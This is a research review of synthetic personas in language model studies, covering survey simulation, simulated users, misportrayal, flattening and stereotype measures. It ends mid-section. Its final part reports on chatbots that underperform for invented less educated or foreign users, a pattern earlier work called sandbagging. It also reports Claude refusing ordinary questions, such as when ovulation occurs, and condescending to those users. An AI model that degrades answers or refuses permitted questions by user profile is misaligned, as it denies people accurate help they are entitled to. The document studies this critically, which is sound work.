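# Synthetic personas as stand-ins for real demographic groups in language model research

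## What a synthetic persona is, and what representing a group would require

A synthetic persona is a written profile of an invented person, given to a language model (a program trained to continue text) with the instruction to act as that person. Researchers also use the term for the text the model produces in the role. Designers and marketers have sketched typical customers since the 2000s, though those sketches could not answer questions as a language model can. According to *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 papers, researchers working with such sketches often did not check whether they matched the real customers.

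Persona prompting means instructing a model to write or answer as a person with stated traits. Here is an invented but typical prompt: "You are a 71-year-old woman from a small town who left school at 15. Write to your electricity company about a bill that seems too high." Her age, the small town and when she left school are descriptors, the phrases that name a group. The model has to supply everything else about her, including her temper, spelling and politeness. Other prompts are written in the first person ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids"), list a few preferences, or include a row of survey data. Batzner and colleagues also count profiles that researchers extract from real chat logs as personas.

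### Three research uses

The first prominent use was in opinion surveys. In *Out of One, Many* (2022, journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, short first-person backstories, each restating the background of a real participant in an American political survey. They then asked the model the survey's questions and called its answers a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model trained on many people's writing contains many different biases and that the right backstory selects among them, whereas most earlier discussion had treated a model's bias as one uniform defect. They looked for what they named "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real subgroups.

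The method has to deal with the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The researcher takes P(B), the mix of backgrounds, from a nationally representative survey. The model supplies only P(V | B), how someone with that background votes. Argyle and colleagues state that the correction works as long as the model gets P(V | B) right. Balancing the backgrounds in a panel of personas does not help if the personas vote differently from the people they represent.

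Researchers use simulated users for a different purpose, to test an AI system in conversation with another model that plays the customer or the student. They do this largely because it is cheaper than using real people. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues paid about $5.33 for each maths-tutoring conversation with a real person and about $0.09 for one with a detailed persona.

Researchers also use personas to rewrite test questions in different voices. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) told models to rephrase existing questions as, for example, a teenager or someone who had not finished high school would, without adding or dropping information. If an AI system then answers fewer questions correctly, the wording is the likely cause, since the information is the same.

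### What a group says and how it writes

These uses depend on content, style or both. Content is what people say, including their opinions, topics and facts. Style is how they write it, including spelling, grammar, length, formality and dialect. A survey persona that picks a candidate needs only the right content, while a simulated user needs the right content and style. A rewritten test question has fixed content and varies only in style.

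A persona prompt tends to affect content more readily than style. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *PersonaFactory* that a short biography may change what a simulated user says without changing how they say it. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) makes the same observation about personas defined by their interests, which leave the model writing in its default style. That style differs greatly from how people type. When Dou and colleagues only told GPT-4o to act as a student, its messages averaged 88 words, compared with 16 for real students.

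Doan and colleagues therefore store style separately from background, with settings for capitals, punctuation, emoji, typos and abbreviations. Even with these explicit settings, the rewriting models followed emoji habits almost always but punctuation habits only moderately. They also lengthened messages for wordy personas but barely shortened them for terse ones.

In PersonaFactory, a model derives the settings from the persona's age, education, digital fluency and native language, so the link between little schooling and bad spelling is the model's guess. Doan and colleagues do not claim that the results are authentic dialect. *AI-human hybrid conversations* instead sorts users into 17 writing styles without using demographics, which it adds afterwards. This keeps stereotypes out of the style, but the resulting personas cannot show how older or less-schooled people write.

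### Why age, schooling and place do not fix a person's writing

The guesses rest on real regularities. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on language and society, reports that younger people use more slang, more stretched spellings such as "niiiice" and shorter sentences. Language also varies by place. The pronoun "yinz", for example, occurs mostly around Pittsburgh. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work that ties education to style, though there is probably less computational evidence for this link. Researchers in computational sociolinguistics have concentrated on gender, age and location, partly because people rarely state their social class in an online profile.

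The causes of these patterns also explain why they are loose. Adolescents use the most non-standard language because their peers push against convention, while working-age adults use the most standard language because they want to be taken seriously at work. Much of the pressure therefore comes from the workplace, and age is only a rough stand-in for it. Retired people drift back towards non-standard forms, so language does not simply become more standard with age. Data from a single point in time also cannot show whether a habit belongs to a stage of life or to a generation that will keep it into old age. A correlation with one trait may also be due to another. In one collection of blogs, features that had predicted the writer's gender stopped doing so once researchers controlled for occupation.

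People also choose how to sound. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, built an online game in which thousands of players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. Each user received around 210 guesses, but the majority still got the sex wrong for 16% of users. Players also underestimated older users' ages, and the error grew with age. One 16-year-old boy wrote hearts and "loveyou", and 77% of players took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends and may have adapted his style to theirs. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, similarly found that people whose gender a classifier got wrong had fewer contacts of their own gender. Both results mainly concern gender. Nguyen and colleagues expected the same of traits such as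 ethnicity and status, but did not test it.

How a person writes also depends on who will read it. Linguists distinguish style, a person's individual habits, from register, the variation that comes with the situation. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) discusses this distinction in its study of AI-assisted writing. For example, a man might text his sister "cant make sat, backs bad again" and write to the benefits office "I am unable to attend my appointment owing to illness." Both are how he writes, but a prompt that gives only his age and schooling leaves the situation open, so the model picks one. A careless researcher may then mistake that choice for a fact about men of his age and schooling.

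### Four standards for a persona

"Representing a group" can mean at least four things:

1. Passing as human: readers cannot tell the persona's text from a person's.
2. Matching the average: across many personas, opinions and habits occur at the same rate as in the group.
3. Matching the variety: the personas differ from one another as much as real members do, and in the same ways.
4. Matching the result: a test with personas comes out as it would with real members.

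Success on one of these is weak evidence for the others. An earlier survey by other researchers had asked people to list four words describing each American party. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own lists in the role of each participant, and about 2,900 judges then read the human and GPT-3 lists. The judges labeled GPT-3's lists human about as often as the real ones (61.2% versus 61.7%), but they guessed the writer's party correctly less often (52.8% versus 60.1%, where chance would give 33%). The shortfall is modest, and Argyle and colleagues read the overall result as support for fidelity.

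An average can hide how much a group's members differ. If half a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the mean is 3, the same as for a hundred personas who all answer 3. In the voting part of the same study, GPT-3 put the Republican share in 2012 at 39.1%, against 40.4% among the real respondents. The gap was larger in 2020, when GPT-3's figure was 47.2% and the respondents' was 41.2%. Among independents with no party leaning, the vote GPT-3 predicted for 2020 matched the real person's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

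Later work has tested variety directly, and the models did poorly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap in the range of behaviour. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether demographic groups that disagree strongly in real life still disagree when a model plays them. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was weak or negative, and was −0.37 when GPT-4o rated the appeal of websites. This study measured variety between groups, which is coarser than variety within a group and presumably easier to reproduce.

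A closer resemblance to real people also doesn't guarantee the right test result. Dou and colleagues asked a model to identify the real student in pairs of tutoring conversations. The model's accuracy was 5.1 percentage points from chance when personas were built on writing style and a length limit, and 14.5 points from chance when they were built on how students interact with a tutor. Yet ratings of the AI tutors based on the second, easier-to-spot personas correlated more strongly with real students' ratings (0.774 against 0.625). Each correlation is based on 27 data points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

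Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found the same problem in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same tasks with the same AI agent, then wrote a persona prompt to correct the differences they had found. The simulated customers became more human in some ways, but the calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with real ones, rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small trial on 50 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues do not take it as proof that prompting must fail. They also found that a simulator can have a less human style but a lower calibration error. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, against 15.3% for people, and its communication style was among the least humanlike, yet it had the lowest calibration error in their main comparison.

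An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose that 30% of group A and 20% of group B write without capital letters, while personas of A do so 95% of the time and personas of B 2% of the time. Suppose also that an AI assistant solves 90% of requests with normal capitals and 60% of those without capitals.

| Invented figures | Real A | Real B | Personas of A | Personas of B |
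|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without capitals | 30% | 20% | 95% | 2% |
| Chance that two random members differ in this | 42% | 32% | 10% | 4% |
| Requests the assistant solves | 81% | 84% | 62% | 89% |

The personas correctly show group A dropping capitals more often, so they would pass a test that checked only which group does this more. But most real members of A use capitals, while almost none of their personas do. The assistant puts group A at a true disadvantage of 3 points, and testing with the personas gives an estimate of about 28. Each message could still pass as human on its own. Researchers call the exaggeration "caricature" and the loss of variety "flattening". They use "misportrayal" for cases where a model describes a group as outsiders imagine it.

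Which standard matters depends on the use. An average is enough for a pollster who wants one national figure. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse service to people with little schooling needs personas that get the same results those people would get, and it hardly matters whether the personas' text passes as human.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If an AI system does worse on questions written in the voice of a persona "with little schooling", the test has measured the system's sensitivity to that text. It has also measured how the system treats people with little schooling only if they write that way, and Truong and colleagues are careful not to claim that their rewrites reflect authentic human patterns.

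Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the real situation it is used to study. Batzner and colleagues rightly treat it as separate from representativeness. A researcher can draw personas in exact proportion to the census and still open every conversation by stating the persona's age, schooling and politics, which real users rarely tell a chatbot.

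## Models speaking as members of a group, compared with real members

The most direct check on a persona is to ask real members of the group the same question. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 members of the group (the in-group) answered as themselves, and 100 people from outside it (the out-group) answered as they imagined a member would. If a model has learned how a group talks about itself, its answers should resemble the in-group's more than the out-group's.

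The identities covered race, gender, both together (such as "a Black woman"), age group and disability. None specified education or the kind of place where someone lives. Four models (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) received the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America" and answered each question about 100 times. The runs date from July and August 2023, so the results describe models that are now more than three years old.

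Wang and colleagues wrote nine questions to match the reasons researchers give for using personas. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two asked about political topics on which the groups differ most in a large election survey. Three were labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. The last three asked for ideas or reactions, for example about the possible harms of an app that rents out personalities, and only the models answered those.

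People and models wrote free text instead of choosing from set answers, which matters because a model can give a plausible opinion for reasons that no member of the group would give. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it "may perceive issues like immigration a bit differently" because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The opinion may well be common among blind people, but the reasoning sounds like a sighted person's guess.

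### Closer to outsiders than to members

Wang and colleagues first deleted phrases that revealed identity, such as "as a woman", then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every model answer, they measured the distance to the nearest in-group answer and to the nearest out-group answer. For example, if those distances are 0.30 and 0.24, the model's answer is closer to the out-group answer. They used a t-test to check whether the average difference across all answers was larger than chance would produce. They also repeated the comparison with five other measures, based on average distances, shared words, or a five-point code for what each answer conveys.

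For the question about life in the group, six measures on four models give 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to the out-group's in 23 of them for "a White person", 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. The two political questions give 48 comparisons, and the corresponding counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. The labelling tasks showed no such effect, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

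The models misportrayed some groups, but Wang and colleagues single out only five of the 16 identities. The counts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all six measures reuse the same answers. In many cases, human members and imitators did not differ significantly from each other. The difference was clearest for Black people and Black women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when members and imitators write nearly the same things, a model being slightly closer to the imitators means little.

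Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers, which may have skewed a few results. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that a model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women by outsiders but none of the 100 answers by women themselves. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 and 2. For men and Millennials, more of the group's own answers than of the imitations were judged to be model-written. Chatbot text is close to other chatbot text, so a few such answers can shift a nearest-distance measure. Wang and colleagues left these answers in because no automatic filter caught them reliably. So few answers probably did not produce the whole pattern, but women and non-binary people are two of the five groups that the models appeared to misportray.

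Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because people usually do not state their race, age or disability in the web text used for training. A blind man posting about immigration rarely mentions that he is blind, so a model cannot learn from his post how blind people talk about immigration. The phrase "a blind person" appears mainly in text about blind people, which a sighted person is at least as likely to have written. The same reasoning could explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race while others do.

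This is a hypothesis, since nobody inspected the training data, but Wang and colleagues tested one of its consequences. Authors' names often appear next to their text, so a prompt that gives a name should draw more on what members of the group have written themselves. The researchers replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and "a Black woman" with "Ebony Washington" or "Imani Pierre". The answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants, though differences remained, and there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. Names like "Emily Miller" and "Connor Miller" helped less for White women and men.

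Using names is the better of the study's two remedies, but it does not help the groups where the problem is most consistent. A model cannot infer from a name that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, or how long they stayed at school.

### Less variety than a hundred people

Flattening was much more uniform than misportrayal. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of each set of model answers with the spread of the in-group's answers, using four measures:

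- the share of words and word pairs that few other answers contain
- the average distance between embeddings
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of different five-point codes in the set

All four models' answers varied less than real members' answers on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five codes in 100 answers. That figure needs some caution, because people coded their own answers while GPT-3.5 coded the models'. The other three measures do not depend on the coding.

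Models given non-binary personas missed some of the experiences that real non-binary participants described. The models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people used "they". One real participant described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

Wang and colleagues trace flattening to the way models learn. During training, a model assigns a probability q to the word that actually comes next and receives a penalty of −log q, called the cross-entropy loss. Likely continuations therefore receive a low penalty, and they argue that this discourages a wide range of answers.

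The argument seems incomplete, because cross-entropy alone does not push a model to give the majority answer every time. Suppose 70% of a group's texts continue with answer A and 30% with answer B. The expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), where q is now the probability the model gives to A. This is smallest when q = 0.7, so a model that minimised it perfectly would give answer B about 30 times in 100, as the group does.

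At least two other causes are plausible. One is "alignment" training, in which companies train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly. Wang and colleagues suspect that it made the GPT models' answers especially uniform, but according to Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), researchers still debate whether it reduces variety. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because all four models had some training beyond plain text prediction. The other is the prompt, since the model received the same short description 100 times, while the 100 human participants each answered from their own experience.

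How long the problem lasts depends on its cause. Wang and colleagues call both failures inherent to current training and expect newer models of the same kind to share them, though they exempt models trained on text explicitly linked to its author's identity. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) treats the difficulties as solvable and suggests prompts with more context and further training on social science data. If flattening comes mainly from prompts with too little context or from alignment training, researchers can do more to fix it than "inherent" implies.

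Raising the sampling temperature is the obvious quick fix for low variety. Temperature, T, changes the probabilities from which a model draws each word. If word i has probability pᵢ, its new probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. At 1.4, two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% move to about 83% and 17%. The higher temperature also makes nonsensical words more likely, and at 1.4 GPT-4 began to write gibberish. Its answers matched the human ones in unusual wording only at that setting, and they still fell short on the other three measures. Raising the temperature mostly loosens the wording, but the personas lack a range of experiences and opinions.

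### Identity as a source of variety

Some researchers use personas only to collect a wider range of ideas, without claiming that the answers represent anyone. Wang and colleagues tested whether demographic descriptors help with this. They compared prompts that gave a race, gender, age or disability with prompts that gave a political leaning, a Myers-Briggs personality type, a star sign or a random biography ("i have a cat named george"). Each kind of prompt produced 99 answers. Demographic descriptors were not necessary to get the widest range of answers from any model. The random biographies did best on three of the four models, although one measure overstated their range because the answers repeated details of the biography. On Wizard Vicuna, star signs and personality types did well.

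This result supports an argument against essentialising, which means treating an identity as a fixed inner nature that explains what a person thinks and does. One question asked for a comment on a friend's post about moving to another planet. A researcher who prompts a model to answer "as a Black woman" assumes that race and gender should change the reply. GPT-4 began its replies as Black women with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and its replies as White men with "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues object that such prompts reinforce the belief that groups differ by nature. A more accurate model would not remove this objection, which applies to the prompt as well as the reply. No experiment can show how much weight the objection deserves, but if giving the model a star sign yields as many ideas as giving it a race, there is little reason to use race.

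### Counting marked words

Recruiting new human participants for every group and question is expensive. Two methods from 2023 instead look for stereotypes mainly in text the models write. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as members of 15 groups, one for each combination of five ethnic groups and three genders. The models, in versions from December 2022 and May 2023, wrote 2,700 descriptions in total.

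The method is based on the linguistic idea that speakers tend to mention a trait when it departs from what they take as the default. For example, American texts often label people as Black or Asian but rarely as White. Cheng and colleagues took White people and men as the default, or "unmarked", groups and looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in descriptions of another group.

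A raw count would be misleading because rare words fluctuate a great deal. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a statistic from Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, a study of political language. Suppose a word occurs a times among the A words written about the group and b times among the B words written about the default. In a background collection of P words, here the other descriptions, it occurs p times. The difference in log-odds is

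δ = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

and dividing it by its estimated standard error gives

z = δ / √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)].

A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96. The background count p pulls both groups' figures together, so a word needs solid evidence before it counts as marked.

In an invented example, each of the three collections contains 10,000 words. "Resilience" occurs 30 times for the group, 5 times for the default and 10 times in the background. Its δ is 0.98 and its z is 3.24, so the word is marked. "Tapestry" occurs 3 times for the group, never for the default and once in the background. Its δ is larger, at 1.39, but its z is only 1.24 because three occurrences could easily be chance, so it is not marked. For a combined group such as Black women, a word has to pass the test twice, once against descriptions of White people and once against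 descriptions of men.

The top words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black personas, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women, and "headscarf" and "religious" for Middle Eastern personas. White personas had words such as "blue", "fair" and "freckles". A standard sentiment program rated none of the top words as negative, so a filter that looks for insults would pass them all. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still confine people to a role, and they cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress.

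Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with human ones that Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) collected for *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*. Black and White Americans had described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of the other race. White people imagining that they were Black used the most stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and counted words from published lists of Black and White stereotypes. These words made up a larger share of the models' descriptions than of the human ones, including those in which people imagined being of the other race.

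The word lists were a crude measure, however. People used a wider range of the stereotype words, while the models used only those that sound neutral or positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used these words even more often for White personas than for Black ones, so by this count its White personas were more stereotypically Black. This is one reason to prefer marked words, which do not depend on a fixed list.

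Cheng and colleagues computed marked words only for the models' text, so their lists cannot show which words would also set real groups apart. Some Middle Eastern women do wear headscarves, for example. A marked word is evidence of misportrayal only if members of the group use it less, or differently, when they describe themselves.

### Scoring caricature

A persona can also be wrong by focusing on identity when the topic is something else. When asked for a non-binary person's forum comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity issues, but it wrote about computers when the prompt said "a person" instead. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures this kind of caricature in two steps.

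The first step, individuation, tests whether the persona's text is recognisable. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments as the persona and 100 on the same topic as "a person". A classifier trained on 80% of these texts then classified the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Every persona scored above that on average, and in an interview setting every one scored above 0.95.

A recognisable persona is not necessarily a caricature, since groups do differ on some topics. Exaggeration therefore measures what makes the text recognisable. Cheng and colleagues collect two more kinds of word with the log-odds method above: words typical of the persona when the prompt names no topic, and words typical of the topic when the prompt names no particular persona. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction, or axis, that runs from "about the topic" to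 "about the identity". The score is

exaggeration = (s − t) / (c − t),

where s is the average similarity of the persona's comments to this axis, t is that of the comments by "a person" on the topic, and c is that of the persona's text with no topic. If t = −0.2, c = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the score is 0.6. The comments have then moved 60% of the way from an ordinary remark about the topic to a general performance of the identity.

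Across 15 personas on an imagined online forum, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interview setting, the 80-year-old persona was among the five highest. Men and women scored low. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, and more specific topics produced less, probably because the identity is the most concrete thing the model has to write about when the topic is vague.

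Lamia, Hossain and Khan, in *Who Holds the Pen?*, have since built on the same definition to study how models retell 197 historical events. The measure is attractive because it needs no human answers, but this is also its main weakness. It compares a persona only with the model's own idea of "a person", so if non-binary people really do mention gender more often when they discuss health, an accurate persona would still get a raised score. A persona with a low score can also still be stereotyped. The women GPT-4 simulated scored low, yet when no topic was given, one of them reviewed a vacuum cleaner that had made her cleaning routine easier.

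### Newer models and nine ways of asking

Both of those studies used models from 2022 and 2023. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five later models with openly available weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma-3-27B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender.

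Non-binary personas generally had the most marked words and the least variety. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did worse than other ethnic groups, while male personas were among the most varied. Using men as the default group probably lowers the count of marked words for male personas, but the measure of variety has no default group and shows the same pattern. The flattening that Wang and colleagues found in 2023 therefore does not seem limited to the four models they tested, although Lutz and colleagues compared personas only with one another on this task, not with real people.

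They also report a new finding: up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in a language other than English, even though all the prompts were in English. The figure for every other ethnic group was at most 0.8%. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt began "Think of a Hispanic woman" or a similar phrase, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, and Gemma-3-27B wrote 69.5%. When the prompt used surnames such as Garcia, the rate was close to zero. Some of these texts mix two languages, and the detection program assigned each to the more likely one, so not all of them were fully in Spanish. Even so, a researcher who used the "Think of" wording might conclude that Hispanic Americans rarely write in English.

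Lutz and colleagues found these differences by systematically varying the prompt. They assigned the role directly ("You are..."), in the third person ("Think of...") or through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about itself. They signalled the group with a plain phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), form-like categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The interview and the surnames produced the fewest marked words on all five models. They also increased variety, though less clearly on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

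Names had helped in the 2023 study too, so this practical advice seems to carry over from one generation of models to the next. But surnames may reduce stereotypes simply because the model responds less to the group or infers a different one. Given "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to suggest a Black American, a model described a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview format more often led models to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant. For Gemma-3-27B, this happened in up to 100% of answers for some combinations, particularly with non-binary personas. Lutz and colleagues excluded such answers, so some of the format's good results are based only on the remaining ones.

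In a second task, Lutz and colleagues gave the personas 100 opinion survey questions that real people had also answered. They measured the gap between each persona's spread of answers and the real group's, where 0 is a perfect match and random answering scores 0.25. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, averaged 0.13. The interview format improved its score from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt named the group outright, but with surnames it stayed at 0.14 in every format. This fits the suspicion that a surname is a weaker signal. It also means that the prompt with the fewest stereotypes is not necessarily the most accurate.

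Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were the worst of the five on marked words and variety, and they did worse than random answering on the survey. Llama-3.3-70B was good at finding a group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, which left almost no probability for the answers other members of the group gave.

### Marked words from real people

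Lutz and colleagues assume that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender, and treat any difference as a warning sign. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected human texts that can be used to check this assumption. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about their traits, values, skills, hopes and average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to those people. The personas ranged from race alone to a full profile that added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The researchers last ran the models in May 2025.

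The real groups also had marked words relative to White participants, but of a different kind. Hispanic personas wrote "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", while Hispanic participants wrote "technical", "science", "god" and "freedom". Asian personas wrote "immigrant" and "kimchi", while Asian participants wrote "learning", "patient", "math" and "anime". "Math" and "anime" would look like stereotypes if a model had produced them, so it is hard to judge a word list without human text for comparison. Each of these groups also had only 21 to 28 people, so a few people with the same interest could put a word on the list.

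The human texts also show how unevenly the models flatten. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored variety as the average distance between the embeddings of a group's texts. These are the results when the models knew only the persona's race:

| Group | Personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

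Real people varied about equally within each group. The personas varied less than real people in every group, and the gap was more than twice as large for each minority group as for White people. The models also made groups differ from the overall average far more than real groups do (0.453 for the models and 0.105 for real groups, on the study's scale).

The comparison is not quite even, because the survey asked people about themselves without mentioning race, while a model prompted only with "You are Black" has little else to write about. Fuller profiles helped somewhat. Overall variety rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with everything included, against 1.910 for people, and the distance between groups shrank from 0.453 to 0.314. Racially coded words still appeared when the prompt also gave the persona's job and relationship status. The human answers were presumably shorter than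 the required minimum of 500 words per question, since writing that much in a survey of up to 30 minutes would mean typing 100 words a minute without a pause. Differences in length could affect some of the scores.

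## Education and rural identity: invented biographies in a test of chatbot accuracy

In the studies described so far, a model spoke as a member of a group. Researchers can also assign the persona to the user and measure whether a chatbot serves some people worse than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) did this for education, English proficiency and country of origin. News outlets reported the work widely in February 2026, after the researchers presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference.

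The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small model with openly available weights. Each prompt contained a short first-person biography followed by a multiple-choice question, except in the control condition, which omitted the biography. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They instructed the models to reply with only one of the answer choices.

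Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored each reply as correct, incorrect, or refused if the model chose no option. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does.

### Four invented users

The main comparison used four biographies, one for each combination of high or low education and native or non-native English:

| | Dr. Sharon Williams | Jimmy | Dr. Anika Patel | Alexei |
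|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Boston | Small town in Texas | From Mumbai, studies in Cambridge | Small village in Russia |
| Schooling | PhD in neuroscience | Little | PhD in astrophysics | Little |
| Written English | Standard | Dialect spellings | Non-native phrasing | Non-native phrasing |
| Pastimes | Violin, climbing, physics books | Fishing, hunting, old cars, whittling | Reading, classical music, green projects | Fishing, old cars, folk music |

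Jimmy's biography includes the sentence "I didn't get much schoolin', so my talkin' ain't always proper," and Alexei's includes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?"

Comparing Dr. Williams with Jimmy cannot isolate the effect of schooling, because their biographies differ in other ways. Jimmy is a man who lives in a small town, hunts, mends cars and spells words as he says them. Dr. Williams reads books on physics, so her introduction is closer in topic to a science exam. If a model does worse after Jimmy's biography, any of these differences could be the reason. This confounding is worst for rural identity, because both users with little schooling live in a small town or village and neither of the highly educated users does.

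Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) introduced this format in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models TruthfulQA questions from users who were either "very educated" or "very uneducated". They were testing whether models endorse misconceptions or give wrong information when the user seems less educated, which they called sandbagging. They suspected that training on human ratings causes this, since a rater who knows little about a topic may prefer an answer that confirms a mistaken belief.

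Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this earlier work used no publicly available models and reported no baseline. They added a baseline, a second set of questions and two more traits. They adapted Dr. Williams from one of the 2022 biographies and had a language model generate the other three in a similar style.

### Accuracy, refusals and tone

On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower with the less educated biographies than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for both Jimmy and Alexei. Llama 3's fell significantly only for Alexei, and only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). GPT-4's fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The largest drops came with Alexei's biography, which combines little schooling with non-native English.

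The combination of low education and foreign origin also raised refusal rates, but only for Claude. Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised it much. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, no more often than they refused users with no biography.

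Some of the refusals are hard to defend. When the user was a less educated Russian, Claude declined to say which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When given no biography, it answered "nuclear" and explained why. It also declined to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the user's stated interests. Another refusal described the material as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". These replies mention hobbies and where the user lives, so Claude was evidently reacting to more than the user's schooling.

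Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and marked condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its replies to highly educated users and of the other models' replies. The description of the method suggests that these are percentages of refusals. If so, the 43.74% amounts to roughly 3% of all Claude's replies to less educated users (assuming equal numbers of questions for Americans and foreigners), though news readers could easily take it to mean almost half. What counted as a refusal is not entirely clear, however, because one of the published examples answers the question: "Bar graph is right answer."

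Several of the examples can also be read as Claude speaking as the user rather than talking down to him. One reply begins "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" and then describes the speaker's own scant schooling and skill at car repair. Another, about investing, includes the line "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude seems to have treated the biography as a role to play, perhaps because the prompt did not specify whose biography it was. This cannot explain every reply, since some address Alexei by name. Where it does apply, a wrong answer or a refusal may reflect how Claude imitates a man with little schooling rather than how it treats one, though the mockery would be offensive in either case.

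### Holding the hobbies fixed

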